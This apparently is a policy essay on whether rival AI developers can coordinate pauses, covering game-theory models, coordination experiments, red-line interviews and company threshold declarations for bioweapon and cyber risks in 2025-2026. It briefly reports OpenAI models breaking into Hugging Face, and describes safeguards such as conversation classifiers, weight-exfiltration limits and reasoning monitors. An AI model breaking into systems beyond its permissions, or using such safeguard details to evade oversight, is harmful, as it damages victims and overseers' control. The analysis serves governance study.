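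### When firms doubt that a rival would ever stop

A firm may also worry that its rival won't stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy" type, but a sane executive who thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. In this version, each firm knows that it is willing to stop, and its trust is the probability it puts on its rival being willing too.

Willing firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop on the same date without waiting for news, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Stopping on the same date usually takes less trust if news is slow. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology, with a hazard of 100 percent a year, so disaster would come after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If news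 takes two years on average, their formulas give the following results.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9 to 17 percent | Either both stop at once or both race forever |
| Above 17 percent | Can always stop at once, and are less likely to race forever as trust rises |

In the middle range, firms race if they expect to race, because neither trusts the other enough to hold back first. Above that range, the chance that two firms willing to hold back will race forever has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing, the limit is 4.4 percent.

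Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can hurt firms in the middle range. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can cheat by continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped. If the news takes years, cheating exposes the firm to the hazard for longer than necessary, so a firm that trusts its rival enough stops on time. If the news comes quickly, checking first adds little exposure, but if both firms check first, neither stops.

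Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing at 8.3 percent. The payoffs are again multiples of current yearly profits, and the first two columns assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date.

| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until news arrives | Stop first while the rival races | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
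| One year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Three months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date than to wait. With a delay of one year, waiting is better, so the agreed date no longer works. A firm that stops first gets only 1.07, compared with 1.18 for racing, so both firms race until disaster. With a delay of three months, stopping first is better than racing forever because a willing rival would soon follow. Racing forever is then no longer certain, but the upper bound on its probability is still 56 percent at this level of trust.

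A shared loss of the inability argument might act as a focal point, giving developers a date on which to stop together. But a developer that can check its rivals quickly will be tempted to let the date pass and see what they do. This problem arises only for a narrow range of trust, about 7 to 12 percent in this example, and it also depends on how dangerous the technology is. With the milder figures from the previous example, including a hazard of 25 percent, firms with 60 percent trust face it only if news about rivals takes between about two and six years. If news takes a year, all that matters is whether trust is above 43 percent.

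For developers that can learn of a stop within months, faster news therefore mostly helps, and the bigger obstacle is a lack of trust. Faster news won't be enough if firms are nearly certain that their rivals won't stop. When a rival loses its inability argument, a developer learns that the rival's model may be dangerous, but the rival's executives may still think the danger is too small to stop for.

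### Models that rivals cannot see

A developer could secretly continue after announcing a pause, or develop faster than the safe pace it promised. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, and a model creates profits and danger only after its release.

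In the earlier example, firms that pace together develop at half speed. If release takes a year, one firm can develop at full speed for a year before its rival finds out. By then the cheating firm is half a year of full-speed development ahead. The rival can punish it by racing, but the lead remains because both firms are now at full speed. A longer delay gives the cheating firm a bigger lead and more time to profit from it.

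With a hazard of 8 percent a year, pacing together is worth 5 in that example. Cheating is worth 4.6 if the delay is six months, 4.8 if it is a year and 5.1 if it is two years. Firms can therefore keep to the safe pace only if the delay is below about 20 months. This limit depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Pacing fails at any delay |
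| 5.5 percent | 3 months |
| 6 percent | 6 months |
| 8 percent | 20 months |
| 10 percent | About 3 years |
| 15 percent or more | Any |

When the hazard is 15 percent or more, the game is a stag hunt, and a firm wouldn't want to race past a pacing rival even if nobody ever found out. Hidden models matter most when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing attractive. Joint racing is an equilibrium however long detection takes, because a firm tied with its rival can't remove the danger alone.

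Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator could make this possible by working inside the company and tracking its unreleased models. They suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their conclusion is compatible with the 2013 model, because the teams in that model have no agreed pace to check and can't react to one another. An evaluator could also confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its models were, which would avoid revealing that rivals were tied.

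The assumption that unreleased models are harmless is doubtful, since one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that cheats in secret also exposes its rival to a danger the rival can't see, and the delay does more harm than the loss of trust alone. Cheating would then be somewhat less attractive to a firm that feared the disaster itself, so it is hard to say whether the delays in the table would become longer or shorter.

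### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race when they can see what their rival does. They recruited members of the public online and put them in pairs, where each player ran a company in a technological race. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward a step and a half.

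Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. If both players chose the safe option, each received 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe option, each received 2. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player received 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

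Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the player who made them. A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who was unsafe throughout faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who was unsafe half the time faced half that. The rules imply the following expected earnings for players who stick to one choice throughout.

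| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best to match the other, as in a stag hunt. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices across rounds, which gave them a strong incentive to break a tie. In a nine-round race against a player who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the chance of a setback from that choice is under 7 percent, and the player can expect about 103 units instead of 59. This is close to the undercutting that drives safety to zero in the 2013 model, except that the other player can respond in the next round.

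Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. Many timed out or failed a test of the rules, so the main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 choices. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. But players made unsafe choices about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which made unsafe choices more often, 64 percent of the time.

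The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, after accounting for race position and the player's own last choice. Players were also more often safe after a rival's safe choice. Both sides of the argument over whether losing the inability argument together leads to restraint or racing can use this result, because people who could see each other's choices tended to spread either caution or recklessness.

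The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being a step further ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han treat these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

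The experiment provides little evidence about whether a tie itself encourages racing, because every pair started level and there were no races with an initial lead to compare with. Leads developed only because players made different choices, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a player there. The finding about position suggests at most that a level player is more tempted to race than a leader and less tempted than a player who is behind.

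The experiment also can't test whether fear of a shared disaster restrains tied developers, because an unsafe player never put the other at risk. All the players saw their rival's choices and progress after every round, so the experiment doesn't show what effect hiding that information would have had. The players were people competing for a bonus of at most £5, not companies with shareholders and safety teams. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend further experiments on transparency, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

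## Whether a capability threshold is clear enough to coordinate on

The players in that experiment saw everything their rivals did. Developers that hope to stop together at a capability threshold will see much less, so each has to guess whether its rivals think they have reached the same point. A focal point works only if everyone interprets it the same way. Two friends who lose each other in a station with a big clock at each end may both think of the clock and still wait in different places.

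### Messages that may not arrive

Even a tiny doubt about what a rival knows can prevent cooperation. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Ariel Rubinstein showed this with two players who must coordinate after only one of them has learned which game they are playing. His argument also applies to the stag hunt between two developers, in which a developer should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too.

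Suppose there is an even chance that models at the current level are dangerous, and only developer A can find out. If they are harmless, both developers do best by racing. If they are dangerous, the developers face the stag hunt, and A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost.

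1. If A finds no danger, it races and sends nothing.
2. If B receives nothing, it is a hundred times as likely that there was no danger as that A's email went missing. B races.
3. If A sends its email and hears nothing back, either the email went missing or B's confirmation did. The email is slightly more likely to be the missing message, because B could confirm only if the email arrived. A therefore puts the chance that B knows at just under half. That is too low to justify pausing, so A races.
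4. If B confirms and hears nothing back, either A never got the confirmation, and so races, or A's reply went missing. B puts the chance that A got it at just under half, so B races too.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. On average, 99 messages arrive before one goes missing. By then both developers know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of steps, yet both race. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna also each need to be two-thirds sure that the other will take the riskier option before taking it themselves, and they never take it, however many confirmations arrive.

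Rubinstein described the example as paradoxical, and two executives who had exchanged fifty confirmations would probably not worry about the fifty-first. The early steps are more realistic. For example, a company that tells a rival about alarming test results and gets no clear answer is in A's position at step 3. The failure to coordinate also depends on the payoffs. If a developer needed to be only 40 percent sure that its rival would pause, A could pause as soon as it found the danger, and B could pause as soon as it heard.

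Meetings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to messages with more realistic timing, and to more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Amodei and Hassabis's panel at Davos was such a meeting, because the other companies' leaders were not on it.

Coordination is easier when a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of leaving one to tell the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that the players can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, a developer that hears from the mediator must be at least two-thirds sure that its rival heard too in order to pause, so both could still pause even if one message in three failed.

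### Small differences of opinion

Two developers could receive the same news and still judge the danger slightly differently. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme modeled this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) as a global game, in which each player has a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

In the earlier stag hunt, racing was worth 3 against a rival that paused and 2 against a rival that raced. Suppose both figures change by the same uncertain amount, *x*, which is higher when the danger is smaller. Pausing is still worth 4 if the rival pauses and 0 if it races. If *x* is above 1, a developer does best to race whatever its rival does. If *x* is below −2, it does best to pause whatever its rival does. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, and if both developers knew *x* exactly, they could either both pause or both race.

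Now suppose each developer's estimate of *x* is slightly off. A developer that estimates *x* at just under 1 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is higher, in which case the rival will probably race. Given those odds, pausing is worth about 2 at most and racing about 3.5, so the developer races. A developer with a slightly lower estimate expects a rival with a higher estimate than its own to race, so it races too. The same reasoning applies at each lower estimate down to −0.5, where an even chance of the rival pausing makes both choices worth 2. The same argument starting from −2 leads developers to pause at every estimate up to −0.5.

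The original payoffs correspond to *x* = 0, so both developers race, even though each would get 4 if both paused. This happens even if their estimates are almost exactly right. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player games like this, small private errors lead both players to the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice.

That result can also favour restraint. If losing the inability argument lowered developers' estimates of the value of racing by even a little over half a unit from the original table, the same small doubts would lead both to pause. The result depends on developers relying mainly on their own estimates. If they rely on the same published test results instead, each has little reason to think its rival is the more optimistic one, and both pausing and racing become possible again.

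### Experiments with a hidden danger point

Developers who fully trust each other's intentions might still not know how far they can safely go. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups behave when they know the threshold for disaster and when they don't. They had 400 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game.

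Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but they were free to ignore both.

In one version, players knew that the group needed 150 chips. The obvious way to reach that total was for each player to buy 15, paying €6 to avoid losing €15. Eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. In another version, the group still needed 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded.

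Cooperation collapsed when the number of chips needed to avoid the loss could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups bought 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of suffering it. Groups that also didn't know the size of the loss did about as badly.

The players' incentives explain the collapse. Uncertainty turned a game much like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With the danger point somewhere between 100 and 200, one more chip improved the group's chance of success by at most 1 percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. A chip that cost €1 therefore returned €2 to the ten players together, but only €0.20 to its buyer.

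A narrower range makes each chip more valuable to its buyer. In this game, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range spans fewer than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, again with ten groups of ten playing each of the five versions of the game.

| Chips needed | Most that one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
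|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18 percent |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range only ten chips wider, all ten groups suffered the loss. The results in the first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they may come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

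Players in these games chose once, whereas developers can learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people, in groups of six, had ten rounds to contribute money. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group contributed too little. When players knew that the group needed $120, nine out of ten groups reached it. When the required sum could be anything from $0 to $240, only three out of ten reached $120, the average requirement.

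Other groups started with the same wide range and received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, four of ten groups reached $120. When it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven of ten did. Seven looks like a large improvement on three, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

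### A public line and an unknown danger

These experiments matter for AI because a developer can publish a capability threshold without anyone knowing what level of capability leads to disaster. Everyone might agree that a model can now find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, but still not know whether a devastating attack becomes likely at that level, well above it or slightly below it. A developer just past the threshold can reason that another month of progress will probably make no difference, just as a player in the experiments could reason about one more chip.

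Governments negotiating over the climate also had to agree on a limit while scientists were uncertain about where the danger began. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 gave them a common target of 2°C, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the countries' pledges virtually guaranteed that they would miss it.

There is reason to expect AI developers to do better than these players. A player who bought a chip received a tenth of its benefit, whereas one of two leading developers would receive about half the benefit of making both of them safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms act as if disaster strikes at some unknown level, and they still stop because each can see and respond to the other's decision. But seeing a rival's choices is not always enough, since Hurlstone and colleagues' players saw one another's contributions after every round and still did worse under uncertainty.

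Disagreement about how bad a disaster would be may matter less. In the 2012 experiment, not knowing the size of the loss did not hurt coordination, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of preventing it. Developers who think a disaster would barely affect their own company do not expect to lose more than they would spend on prevention.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

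A precise threshold is easier to recognise but may measure the wrong thing. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard this objection in their interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

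Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Opinion on such limits was divided, and even supporters saw problems. Field and colleagues call the main one the specification problem. A forecasting researcher told them that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, "AI that improves itself without human help" describes the worry fairly well, but two companies could argue for months over whether a model fits the description. Both could easily check whether a model scores 80 percent on a particular programming test, but a harmless model could pass and a dangerous one could fail.

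Choosing one milestone would be hard, because the interviewees named different ones. One suggested a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another was watching for models that complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Others mentioned AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, or models that nobody understands at all. Each is a reasonable place to stop, so a company that stops at one could find its rivals still heading for another. One frontier researcher expected the change to be gradual, in which case no single moment would stand out.

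Field and colleagues' interviewees also worried that a threshold set too early could block useful work, and that one set too late would be no help when people needed it. A researcher at a frontier company expected early thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits, and often said so unprompted.

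The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted may have had stronger views than those who declined. The interviews also took place almost a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an event that might have changed some of their views. A threshold for cyberattacks may be easier to define than one for automated research, because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. But developers have to use exercises in place of attacks on real infrastructure, so they can't avoid the specification problem entirely.

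A more precise capability threshold also doesn't remove the uncertainty that made Barrett and Dannenberg's groups fail. A narrow range helped some of their players, but it was a range for the danger itself. If an exact test score replaces a vague threshold, developers will know exactly when they have crossed it, but they won't be any better at predicting when disaster will happen.

### A referee and a rule agreed in advance

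A rough threshold may be clear enough if a third party decides when a model has crossed it, because developers can follow that decision without agreeing with it, as footballers do with a referee's. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor could make the decision. Like the mediator in the email game, it would give developers one estimate to rely on instead of several private ones. It could also weigh many kinds of evidence rather than a single score, which would ease the specification problem. However, companies can dispute a judgement more easily than a number, and a former frontier researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

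But Barrett and Dannenberg's players already had most of what a referee could offer, since the experimenters told them all the same range and they could see one another's pledges. They failed because each gained by buying fewer chips, and an announcement wouldn't have changed that. But because a €1 chip always returned at least €0.05 to its buyer, a fine of just over €0.95 for each chip a player didn't buy would have made it worthwhile to buy all 20, whatever the others did. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement when the danger point is very uncertain, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

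An if-then rule sets in advance what developers must do if the evaluator makes a certain finding. It could include a penalty like the one in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. The penalty would begin at a known point, even though the point at which disaster would begin might be unknown. Developers could agree on the rule before anybody knows who will reach the threshold first, and those who doubt that AI will ever reach it would lose little by signing.

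### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed combining an evaluator with if-then rules in its response to *Pacing the Frontier*. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to write guidelines for managing a rapid improvement in AI capabilities, including thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. CAISI would take advice from AI companies, chipmakers and evaluators such as METR. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff inside frontier companies.

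If automated research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing models to wider use or making further automation safer. IFP thinks progress could still be much faster than today's under these measures, and it doesn't think current automation justifies them.

CAISI would still have to define the thresholds, and IFP leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the capabilities it produces. Speed would be hard to agree on. IFP notes that Anthropic's measurements suggest its Mythos models set a faster trend, while the research organisation Epoch AI had found no acceleration as of August 2026. If the rule had depended on acceleration, CAISI would have had to decide between these two findings. CAISI's staff inside the companies would help, because they could see evidence that outsiders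 can't.

The response to a crossed threshold is vaguer still. Crossing one would "trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources", and companies wouldn't have to follow the guidelines to the letter. IFP says that the main value lies in planning for the day after an explosion in capabilities, and it doesn't ask anyone to commit to particular rules. That is sensible for a planning exercise, but a weak basis for a focal point. A developer that heard CAISI's announcement would know that its rivals had heard it too, but not what they would do. To be two-thirds sure that they would pause, it would need a rule that specified the response, and preferably a penalty for breaking it.

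Moving resources instead of leaving them idle is a more promising idea, because it reduces what a developer loses by pausing. In the stag hunt, a developer that pauses while its rival races gets 0. If using the spare computing power to serve more customers raised that payoff to 1, the developer would need to be only half sure, instead of two-thirds sure, that its rival would pause. With any payoff above 1, pausing would be the better choice against a rival equally likely to pause or race. The small private errors in Carlsson and van Damme's model would then lead both developers to pause.

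CAISI's guidelines would apply only in the United States, so IFP also wants the American and Chinese governments to develop guidelines together. The two governments may not see the same danger. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, was impossible or years away. He said Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Companies that don't expect to reach a threshold are unlikely to treat it as an obvious place to stop, though they may think they would lose little by agreeing to it.

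## What developers did as their inability arguments lapsed

The leading developers began to lose their inability arguments in 2025. They had no shared auditor and no if-then rule, so each company decided for itself when it had reached a threshold and what to do next. The record since then therefore shows how developers behave without an agreement.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Within three months in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each found it could no longer confidently rule out a model giving people dangerous help with such weapons. The table marks a declaration as precautionary if the company tightened its safeguards before it had confirmed the capability.

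| Date | Developer and model | Conclusion | Precautionary? | Time since the previous declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out its threshold | Yes | |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated the model as "High" without definitive evidence | Yes | About two months |
| 1 August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning level, with the threshold itself undecided | Yes | 15 days |

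All three companies released their models with extra safeguards.

The danger was roughly the same in each case, so this was a synchronized loss in the strict sense. Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company worried about a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", making a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI defined High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a level at which a model makes an attacker with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties.

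None of the three companies stopped development, and Anthropic at least had prepared. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model had not needed the stricter safeguards, but that the company began building them because it expected a later model to need them. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the main measures. Classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, block a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Because the weights are so large, copying them under this limit would take a thief a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice.

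Anthropic said these safeguards used only a moderate amount of extra computing power. That may explain why tied developers behaved better than the 2013 race model predicts, since a company whose classifiers are ready by launch day can switch them on without falling far behind. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the three companies would have done if safeguards had required a six-month wait.

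Google moved from an inability argument to a control argument in a single document. It tested Deep Think without safeguards and found that the model helped with some stages of an attack, but Google needed more study to decide whether this help reached its threshold. It then released the model with usage monitoring and account bans, relying on an internal safety case that these and other measures dealt with the risks.

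xAI had a similarly worrying result but declared no threshold. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, the company reported that the model's biology abilities significantly exceeded those of human experts, and called this its area of highest concern. It still judged its models to pose a generally low risk of malicious use, because governments already have strong controls against the spread of weapons. Its added protection included a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. If that protection was weaker than its rivals', attackers could simply have used Grok instead.

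### Google's change of mind

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* said that the company at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the threshold, but that later analysis confirmed it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer and generally stronger model, did not reach even the early-warning level for these weapons.

Google DeepMind (2025) had meanwhile changed its threshold in the third version of its safety policy, published in September. A model now reaches the threshold if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, rather than if it would substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's abilities. Google called the new threshold better calibrated to real-world harm. A model that knows a great deal of biology may well fall below it if attackers would still fail in the laboratory.

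Google had new evidence too. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for trained users but gave people with less training little help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, helped pay for the trial.

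But OpenAI did not reverse its position as Google had. It had applied High safeguards for biology to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence, and was still treating its recent models as High in February 2026. A pause that depended on all three companies having crossed the line would have lost Google in November, even though the danger had not obviously changed. Google also revised its definition between its two reports, so the reversal alone doesn't show that it had been too worried in August.

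The question was open again by August 2026. Google DeepMind reported in the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (2026) that the model had reached the early-warning level. Some expert testers got accurate, usable information for every stage of the two attack scenarios they tried. But the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to some of the details, so Google ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the threshold itself.

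In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, however, that the model had not crossed a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI expected to lose its inability argument for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rated that coding model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help attackers, and warned that OpenAI expected models to cross that line in the near future. GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short of High, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, but the next Codex model reached it.

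| Date | Developer and model | Conclusion | Precautionary? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High | Yes | Release the same day, with safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Could not rule out Critical | Yes | A pause in internal work that did not meet new controls |
| August 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Early-warning level reached, threshold not reached | No | Release with updated safeguards |
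| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical | No | Release from 3 September, with full hacking abilities for a small group only |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Could not rule out various thresholds | Apparently | Two weeks of access for vetted defenders, then general release |

OpenAI went from High to Critical in just under seven months. Google was still ruling out that its models had reached its own cyber threshold six months after OpenAI had stopped ruling out High. Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", but a Google model could reach one and still be far below Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale.

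Part of the gap between the companies may come from how they test. On Google's benchmark of key hacking skills, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November. By then Google had written a second set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of those from start to finish. Google judged that the model had reached its early-warning level but not its threshold. It came to the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Writing harder tests is sensible when a model outgrows the old ones, but it also lets a developer keep its inability argument for longer, so two developers with similar models could lose the argument many months apart.

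OpenAI did not delay GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gave the same reason for extra safeguards as Anthropic had in 2025. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it was using its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes part of this stack, in which automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model that is worse at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests. It then extended the approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with High safeguards for cyberattacks.

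Limits on access became more common as the models improved. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that in July 2026 Google offered 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, only to governments and partners because of its potential risks. Google gave the general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash stronger safeguards and released it widely, according to its *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.

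Google followed a similar pattern with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, four weeks after OpenAI had declared Astra Critical. The model went first to cyber defenders in the company's Fairwind Program, who received a version without the usual guardrails, according to the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. In early testing the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as writing that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

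*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews Google's safety documents and reports that the company "cannot rule out various thresholds", but its summary does not list them. Google's decision to begin with cyber defenders suggests that hacking was a concern, though that is only an inference.

About two weeks after the announcement, Google opened Argon to subscribers and developers worldwide. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of defence against users who try to trick the model: checks on each request and its context, detectors inside the model for requests that only look harmless, and continuous monitoring of its reasoning. The limits on access lasted about as long as the gap between OpenAI's and Google's biology declarations in 2025. A two-week head start gives defenders time to fix some flaws, but the delay is a very small sacrifice for a developer.

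### Did anyone hold back because a rival had crossed the line?

In their 2025 announcements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each explained their decisions by their own test results and what their own models might do. Google's declaration came only 15 days after OpenAI's, hardly enough time to test a model, build safeguards and change a release plan in response.

Access limits are the closest thing to an exception. BOL News points out that Google's restrictions on Argon followed similar ones at other leading companies. Google may have copied its rivals, as the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to do, or it may have reached the same answer independently. Either way, the companies adopted similar rules about who may use a dangerous ability first, but not about how fast to develop the next one.

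Google also presented Argon as a response to its competitors. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, Kavukcuoglu said that it outperformed other frontier models. The article also reports that Argon, Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 all scored 68 percent on a test of fixing security flaws, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67. The four developers were nearly tied, at least on defensive skills.

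### The pauses of summer 2026

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026. They did so after their own systems had caused trouble.

OpenAI found on 20 July that its models had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

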